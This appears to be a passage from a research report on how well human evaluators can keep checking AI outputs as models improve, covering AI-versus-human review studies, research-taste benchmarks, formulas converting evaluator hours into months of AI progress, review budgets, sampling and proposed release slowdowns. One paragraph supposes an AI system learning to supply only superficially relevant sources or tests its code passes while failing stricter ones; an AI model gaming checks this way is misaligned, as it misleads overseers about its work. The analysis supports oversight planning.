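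The AI's lower rate of incorrect claims is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences between reviews. But the study couldn't count missed flaws, since nobody knew how many the manuscripts contained. A review can make no false claims and still overlook an error that invalidates the paper. The researchers could have measured both incorrect criticisms and missed flaws by planting errors in the manuscripts, as in the BMJ trial.

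In studies with other judges, AI had a smaller lead or none. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 49% of comparisons, and at least as good as the worst in 73%. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did but were less often correct, the opposite of what King and Worthington found about errors. The later study used a newer model, which may explain the difference.

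*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the largest trial, in which the AI conference AAAI added an AI review to the human reviews of nearly 23,000 papers. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. But 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. Li, who collected about 20 such studies, mentions one in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

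Together, the studies suggest that a current model finds problems in a finished paper about as well as a good human reviewer, and possibly better. They provide much less evidence about how well a model can then decide whether the paper's conclusions are reliable, which evaluators in AI safety have to do. King and Worthington's reviewers were supposed to help authors improve their papers, not to make that decision.

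### Where people still lead

METR's November update included two tasks that depend on judgment. Models did worse than people at the first, scoring philosophical arguments. In the second, they designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers assessed. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The models had clearly improved, though they could evidently pass the bar without designing tests that METR found useful.

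The evidence closest to safety work comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly worse than people and might have been no better than guessing.

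In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Only a score under about 40% would be unlikely to result from bad luck. A score that low would mean the model's choices were related to something experts care about, but in the wrong direction, for example because it chose ambitious plans when the experts preferred feasible ones. After three months, newer models were no closer to the human score.

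People lead on this task, but their score isn't impressive either. They agree with the experts' labels only 77% of the time, so they often disagree about which proposal is better, and the labels themselves must contain errors.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals that experts had classified as sound or unsound. On average, the models accepted 91% of the sound proposals but rejected only 35% of the unsound ones. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but were far too lenient. When the researchers told them to be much more critical, they rejected 85% of the unsound proposals. Their overall accuracy score rose only from 49% to 57%, however, which suggests that they now rejected many sound proposals too.

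A model that judges proposals badly may also write weaker ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI ideas lower, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for chance of success. Ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good directions that people had overlooked.

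### Why slow feedback may hold AI back

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model can go through thousands of programming problems a day. To learn the same way which research proposals are worth funding, it would need someone to carry out thousands of them, and each could take months.

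Developers can use human ratings instead, but these are noisy if experts agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time. Training on them also rewards proposals that merely sound good.

People rarely get prompt feedback on research plans either, so their lead may be fragile. AI could overtake them without becoming superb, perhaps through general improvements in reasoning and without special training. Progress on METR's test-design task suggests this could happen, while the *TASTE* rerun suggests otherwise.

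Developers may also find ways to make the feedback faster. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes a point at which an agent could have continued its work in two ways, runs both to the end, and scores the results. A model then has to pick the better way using only what was known at that point. For example, a hasty piece of code and a clean one may pass the same tests today, but the clean one will be easier to change later. Because computers produce the right answers, developers can generate many questions of this kind and train on them. The method works for choices whose consequences appear within a run of the agent, but it cannot test the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

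### Signs that the lead is closing

A higher score on one test of judgment would not be enough. On *TASTE*, a model that scored 70% would have a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%, which includes the human score of 77%. To tell 70% from 77%, the researchers would need about 165 pairs, nearly twice as many as the test has now. They would also need new pairs whose labels no model could have seen in training, and scores that kept rising over several successive models.

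Results of real experiments would be more convincing than agreement with experts. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed small experiments based on seven recent papers, ranked them, and predicted which would pass a preset threshold. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had written down. AI models also judged the experiments' value, so even the advantage over a random pick may partly reflect shared opinions. The lead would be shrinking if models' top choices clearly beat the first experiments they wrote down and then matched the choices of experienced researchers, with people assessing the results.

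Another sign would be whether people use the work. METR's staff could report how many AI-designed tests they adopt for their own evaluations, a number that currently seems to be zero. Adoption would also provide some feedback, because users eventually find out whether a test measured what they wanted.

Without waiting for such studies, a team can give each new model the same planted flaws and judgment calls as its evaluators, and record the model's and the evaluators' scores separately for testable outputs, checkable outputs and judgment calls. If the evaluators' advantage on judgment calls shrinks over two or three models in a row, the team should expect to lose it and decide in advance who or what will judge those outputs. It should also record which flaws only people caught, because an evaluator who scores lower than the model overall is still worth having if she finds flaws that the model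 misses.

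## How many months of AI progress better evaluators are worth

A team of specialists that adopts the main measures for improving evaluators can probably offset four to seven months of AI progress. A team that starts with generalists doing specialist work might offset nine to twelve months. Both estimates come from converting each gain into extra hours of checking, and those hours into months. They are rough because no experiment has measured how much better evaluators must become each time AI systems improve.

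### The gains side by side

The table applies to an evaluator who starts with a d′ of about 1.4.

| Measure | Likely gain in d′ | Cost | Delay | Can a team repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace outsiders with tested specialists | about 1 | 7 hours of testing per candidate, and higher pay | weeks to months | no |
| Introductory training | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 day each | days | only as a refresher |
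| Practice on planted flaws | unmeasured | 10 to 40 hours each | weeks | yes, with fresh cases |
| Twice the time per output | about 0.5 | twice the hours | none | until she reaches her ceiling |
| Three evaluators instead of one | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.3 to 3 times the hours | none, if staff are free | hardly, since further people add little |
| Checklists and scoring guides | unmeasured | a few days of writing | days | yes, as new flaws turn up |
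| Tests and proof checkers | can replace most reading of testable outputs | writing the specification | days to months | yes |
| Five more IQ points | 0.04 | 4 to 12 years of university | the same | no |

The figure for extra time comes from the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 40% of flaws in 20 minutes and 60% in 40 minutes. Her d′ rises by 0.5 if she raises no more false alarms. The gain in d′ from using three evaluators ranges from 0.2, if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, to 0.5, if the correlation is 0.3.

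### Why the gains overlap

Adding up the rows would overstate what a team can achieve, because the improvements overlap. A course might teach an outsider to ask whether an experiment had a comparison group, but a specialist hired in her place would probably ask that without the course. Extra time and extra people also overlap, because a second reader often finds flaws that the first would have found in another half hour.

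Shared training also makes evaluators more likely to make the same errors. Suppose three evaluators each have a d′ of 1.37 and an error correlation of 0.3, and together reach about 1.9. A course raises each of them to 1.62, but it teaches them all to look for the same things, so the correlation rises to 0.5. Together they now reach about 2.0, a gain of only 0.1 compared with 0.25 for each member. Sending one member on a statistics course and another on a security course would probably avoid some of this loss.

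Nobody has measured the total overlap. A third of the combined gain seems a reasonable guess.

### Turning hours into months

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, provides one of the few measurements of the checking ratio (checking time divided by production time). On 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves, and other experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, a ratio of 0.27. Software recorded the assessment times, but the experts reported their own production times. The assessments were also not very reliable. When further experts re-rated model outputs that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings preferred the model's version.

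The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to the latest figures from Kinniment and colleagues. If tasks grow at the same rate and the ratio of checking time to working time stays at 0.27, the average task a year from now would take a person 67 hours, and checking it would take 18 hours instead of just under two.

The general formula follows in two steps. If the doubling time is D months, tasks are 2^(t/D) times as long after t months, and so are the hours needed to check them. A team that multiplies its hours per output by k can therefore keep up until 2^(t/D) equals k, which happens after

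t = D × log₂(k)

months. If checking hours grow more slowly or more quickly than task length, say in proportion to length raised to the power a, the result is D × log₂(k) ÷ a. An a of 0.5 means that the hours grow with the square root of task length.

| Assumption | Twice the hours | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, D = 3.6 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Square root, D = 3.6 | 7 months | 24 months | 48 months |
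| Fixed share, D = 7 | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| Square root, D = 7 | 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Power of 1.5, D = 3.6 | 2.4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The checking ratio cancels out of the formula, so doubling review hours gains a team the same number of months whether its reviews take 1% or 27% of production time, provided that share doesn't change as tasks get longer.

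If doubling the hours adds about 0.5 to d′, any other change that adds 0.5 is also worth one doubling time. (The gain would be similar if the extra hours provided completely independent evidence, since doubling them would then multiply d′ by √2, from 1.37 to 1.94.) On this scale, five IQ points are worth nine days, training is worth three weeks to three months, using three evaluators instead of one is worth six weeks to three and a half months, and using specialists instead of outsiders is worth about seven months.

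Training specialists, assigning three to each output and giving them twice as long would be worth a total of 6 to 10 months of AI progress, or 4 to 7 after subtracting a third for overlap. If the evaluators are outsiders, replacing them with specialists first brings the total to 9 to 12 months. Either team would spend up to six times as many hours on each output as before.

### Which growth rate is realistic

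No one has shown that checking hours grow as slowly as the square-root rows assume. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that they grow in proportion to the length of the task. It treats a task as a chain of decisions. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time will get all 100 decisions in a chain right only 37% of the time, so a person has to check its work at regular intervals. A chain twice as long needs twice as many checks. Better agents need less frequent checks, which reduces the hours, but the hours still double when the task is twice as long.

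Liang's conclusion follows almost directly from his assumptions, as he acknowledges, and his simulations only confirm the algebra. He says it could fail if a machine did the checking, if one high-level decision settled many smaller ones, or if an agent learned during the task what the person wants. A reviewer could also come closer to the square root if she had already approved most of the parts of a long program. For unfamiliar work, a fixed share seems the safer assumption.

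The last row of the table may fit research better. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time scientists need to check AI contributions depends on how new the work is, what evidence is available and how much the researcher knows, so nobody can infer it from the length of the output. More capable models may also take researchers into fields they don't know. If longer tasks are also less familiar, the checking ratio rises, and the same extra hours cover fewer months of AI progress.

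The doubling time may also change. Naam found slower growth on OpenAI's real work than the benchmark trend implied. But METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives that estimate a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time may already reflect some of that speedup. If D fell to 1.8 months, ten times the hours would cover six months of AI progress instead of twelve.

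### Hours and understanding

The formula overstates the value of extra time for an evaluator near her ceiling, because it assumes the hundredth hour is as useful as the first. Evaluator B from the earlier example caught 40% of flaws in 20 minutes and 44% in 40 minutes. Doubling her time raises d′ by only 0.1, which is worth about three weeks of progress instead of the formula's 3.6 months.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the related point that a company can't expand its evaluation capacity quickly, because experience takes years to accumulate. In their model, capacity is experience multiplied by hours. Even this overstates how much extra hours help, since it implies that someone with half the experience can catch up by working twice as long. For example, the outsiders who took GPQA might have done little better with a week per question.

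The larger multiples in the table apply only to evaluators who understand the field and are short of time. For other evaluators, how many months of AI progress the improvements are worth depends mainly on hiring.

### Splitting a long review

Reviewing each output for a hundred times as long as now would take about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. Few developers would wait that long for one reviewer, so they would have to divide the work among several.

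In Liang's model, the calendar time a large enough team needs grows only with the square root of the task's size, but the total hours still grow in proportion to the size. Dividing the work probably increases the total. Suppose the first two hours of an 18-hour review go on understanding the project. If six people share the review, each needs those two hours, and the total rises to 28. Spent on finding flaws, the extra ten hours would have let the team keep pace with another 2.3 months of AI progress.

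One evaluator could read the whole project to catch flaws in how its parts fit together, and give colleagues specific questions, such as whether a statistical test is valid, that they can answer without learning the rest. Her pace then limits how fast the team can work.

### When there is more to check

So far the number of outputs has been held constant, but AI systems that can do longer tasks usually also do more of them. The evaluator hours needed grow with task length multiplied by the number of tasks. If length doubles every 3.6 months and number every 12, the hours needed double every 2.8 months, and a tenfold increase in evaluator hours is enough for only about nine months.

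*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes that go into live use each week. If each change had 200 lines and a person read 200 lines an hour, reading them all would take more than 1,300 hours a week. A reviewer who can read carefully for four hours a day covers 20 hours a week, so Stripe would need more than 65 full-time reviewers. The report doesn't cover how thoroughly anyone reviews the changes now.

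A team with fixed hours has to leave some outputs unchecked. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share it can cover:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (hours available ÷ hours needed)

where m is the share that machines can check. If m is 0.2 and people have half the hours they need, the team covers 60% of outputs. When the number of outputs doubles, it covers 40%.

Teams can also keep up the number of reviews but let their quality fall. Gan reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite rising submissions. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers are less confident in them. This pattern would fit reviewers having too much to read, though shorter reviews are not always worse, and reviewers may just be more honest about their doubts.

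More accurate systems don't necessarily solve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so it approves one and a half times as many harmful ones. People also miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, so halving the number of flaws may not halve the number that get through.

Managers also have a reason to let reviews lapse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that if experts reviewed every output in *GDPval*, GPT-5 could make them at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake. Cutting the review raises that limit immediately, while the harm from missed flaws comes later and may fall on someone else.

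### A budget for twenty evaluators

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to verify the results. Suppose a developer does budget for verification, at $3 million a year for a team of 20. *GDPval* valued expert review at about $47 an hour based on median wages, but notes that its experienced experts would cost more. At $100 an hour, including overheads, the budget pays for 30,000 hours a year, or 1,500 per person.

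The team should first spend about 140 hours testing everyone on planted flaws. Training, practice, refreshers for four new models a year and regular work without AI take about 150 hours per person, or 3,000 for the whole team. Preparing test cases takes about another 2,000 hours. That leaves nearly 25,000 hours for reviewing, about 1,250 per person.

| | Code | Medical advice | Research judgment |
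|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewing hours a year | 10,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Buy first | automatic tests, and fixed rules for low-risk changes | clinicians from the right field | specialists who know different methods |
| Buy next | a second reader for risky changes | a second reader, with a third to settle disagreements | whole days for each project |
| What the hours cover | 10,000 changes of 200 lines, read once | 19,500 short answers | 230 projects of 40 hours, each read by three people |

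The eight code reviewers can read about 190 changes a week, or 15% of what Stripe's agents produce. Doubling their number would only bring that to 30%, so the first purchase has to reduce how much people need to read. *Beyond Code Generation* recommends automating checks on low-risk changes and saving people's attention for the others. The reviewers might then read every change to login and payment code, and a random sample of the rest.

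For medical advice, a team that lacks subject knowledge would gain most by buying it. Clinicians who cost twice as much as generalists would halve the hours the budget covers, losing 3.6 months, but they would raise d′ by about 1, gaining 7.2 months. By this estimate, a clinician is worth up to four times a generalist's pay. Catalini and colleagues warn that experts' wages can rise faster than their efficiency. If clinicians cost more than four times as much as generalists, the team would do better to keep its generalists and give them more time, as long as they haven't reached their ceiling. At double pay, the six clinicians would cover just under 10,000 answers a year instead of 19,500, so they too would need to choose which ones to read.

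A fixed budget runs out fastest on research judgment. With a checking ratio of 0.27, a project that would take a person 40 hours needs about 11 hours from each of three evaluators. If projects keep growing at the present rate, in a year they would take a person 400 hours, and the same six evaluators could review 23 of them instead of 230. Using varied specialists should come first, and longer reviews should follow only if a test under two time limits shows that the extra time helps.

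### Checking a sample

The pessimistic figures assume that people check every output. They may not need to. Lijo's paper contains a simple model of when checking is worthwhile. If finding a flaw takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and overlooking it costs c minutes later on, checking pays only when the share of flawed outputs is above

κ ÷ (c − R)

If a flaw takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through, the threshold is a flaw rate of 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system is below the threshold, a team needs a sample of about 352 outputs (3 ÷ 0.0085) with no flaws.

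That number holds only if the evaluator never misses a flaw. If she catches 70% of flaws, she needs about 500 clean outputs. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, that is 84 hours of work, which the team in the example could easily repeat for every new model.

Research is much less suited to sampling. Suppose a flaw takes five hours to find and wastes 10,000 hours if it gets through, perhaps because a year of further work builds on it. The threshold falls to 0.05%, and the team would need 6,000 clean projects to show that it can stop checking. Checking them at 11 hours each would take 65,000 hours, more than twice the whole budget.

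Sampling is also likely to miss rare, serious failures. If a model does something dangerous in one output out of 10,000, a sample of 500 outputs has a 95% chance of containing no example. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often ordinary mistakes occur, but a team worried about sabotage has to check every output that could do great harm.

Checking less because a system seems reliable is risky if the impression is wrong. In Lijo's model, someone who believes that flaws are ten times rarer than they are saves 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 overall, because of the damage from missed flaws. He tested the idea on an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs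 instead of none. People might react less strongly, since the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing.

When training a model, developers can get more out of each expert judgment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a weaker AI grader to imitate an expert's written assessments and had the expert correct it periodically. They got the full benefit of training from a tenth as many expert judgments for plans of AI safety experiments, and from a third as many for short stories. By the formula, a tenfold reduction is worth 12 months of AI progress.

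This goes beyond unaided evaluation, because an AI grader does most of the scoring, and a stronger AI model stood in for the expert in both experiments. A human expert's judgments would presumably be noisier. Still, the grader was much less robust when it learned only from the expert's scores and not from the reasons, so evaluators may help developers much more if they write down why they rejected an output.

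### Asking for outputs that are easy to check

An evaluator can also find flaws faster by asking for work in a different form. She might require a test for each function, the exact passage that supports each claim, or five small code changes instead of one large one.

Lijo's model suggests that helping reviewers find flaws faster improves quality more than making the system more accurate does. With the same costs as before and a system that makes a mistake in 5% of outputs, a reviewer who knows the error rate should spend about nine minutes on each output, which leaves flaws in 0.85% of them. If the error rate halves, she should spend about five minutes, and flaws still remain in 0.85% because she checks less. If the time needed to find a flaw halves instead, she should spend about six minutes, and flaws remain in only 0.42%.

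The exact figures depend on assumptions that real work won't meet, such as at most one important flaw per output and a reviewer who knows the true error rate. But some evidence suggests that the effort required for checking matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people checked an AI system's work more closely when checking took less effort or when a mistake would have worse consequences.

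The number of months gained by changing the form of an AI's output depends on whether the new form keeps checking hours from growing. Splitting one change into five may halve the reading time, a one-time gain of 3.6 months. A proof checker removes the growth almost entirely for the parts of a task that someone can specify. For research judgment, a clear account of the method and the raw data will save an evaluator time, but they will still need about as long as before to decide whether the experiment measures the right thing.

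Rewarding work for being easy to check is also risky. A system might learn to supply passages that only look relevant, or tests that its code passes even though it would fail stricter ones. The evaluator can guard against this by writing a few tests herself and checking a random sample of the sources.

### Moving people to where they still lead

If models review papers and forecast events about as well as people do, a team gains little by having people repeat that work, except when people catch flaws the models miss. The team can move those hours to judgments where people still do better, such as choosing between safety research proposals or scoring philosophical arguments.

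In the budget example, each code reviewer replaced by better tests frees 1,250 hours, enough for 38 more research reviews a year with three readers each. Moving all 14 other evaluators to research would multiply the hours spent on research by 3.3, which is worth about six months of AI progress. In practice it would be worth less, because a programmer or a clinician can't simply switch to designing experiments on AI models. The team would have to retrain or replace most of them.

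The supply of such specialists may also shrink. Gan argues that people learn to judge work partly by doing it when they are junior, so a company that automates junior work now will later have fewer senior staff who are good evaluators. He describes this as untested. If he is right, the shortage would appear only after several years, and the time horizon would have doubled many times by then if the present trend continues.

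### Slower releases

The options so far all change the evaluators, and the remaining one is to slow the development of AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit as one of five principles for American legislation. Under the limit, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

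Sixty days is 55% of a 3.6-month doubling time, and ninety days is 82%. A single delay of 60 to 90 days would help evaluators as much as 46% to 77% more hours per output. A team with no spare specialists would find it very hard to add that many hours by hiring.

But the proposed wait slows only the use of AI in building the next model, so its value depends on how much of the progress comes from that use. A developer could still sell the new model to customers on the first day, and evaluators would have to judge its work at once. Lifland, an AI forecaster, and his colleagues modelled a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. They expect it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Their forecasts are very uncertain, but a total delay of roughly one doubling time is much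 less than a reader might expect from "60 to 90 days for every new model".

A lasting slowdown would help more than a single delay. If regulation stretched the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, each improvement in the evaluators would offset twice as many months of AI progress, and after a year the budget for research reviews would still cover a third of what it did at the start, instead of a tenth. Lifland wants waits longer than 90 days and would prefer a pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

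Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more positive because it lets a company practise. The wait is 13% of a doubling time. In 14 days, the six research evaluators in the budget example could review about nine projects by the new model before it started work on its successor, compared with 38 to 57 in 60 to 90 days.
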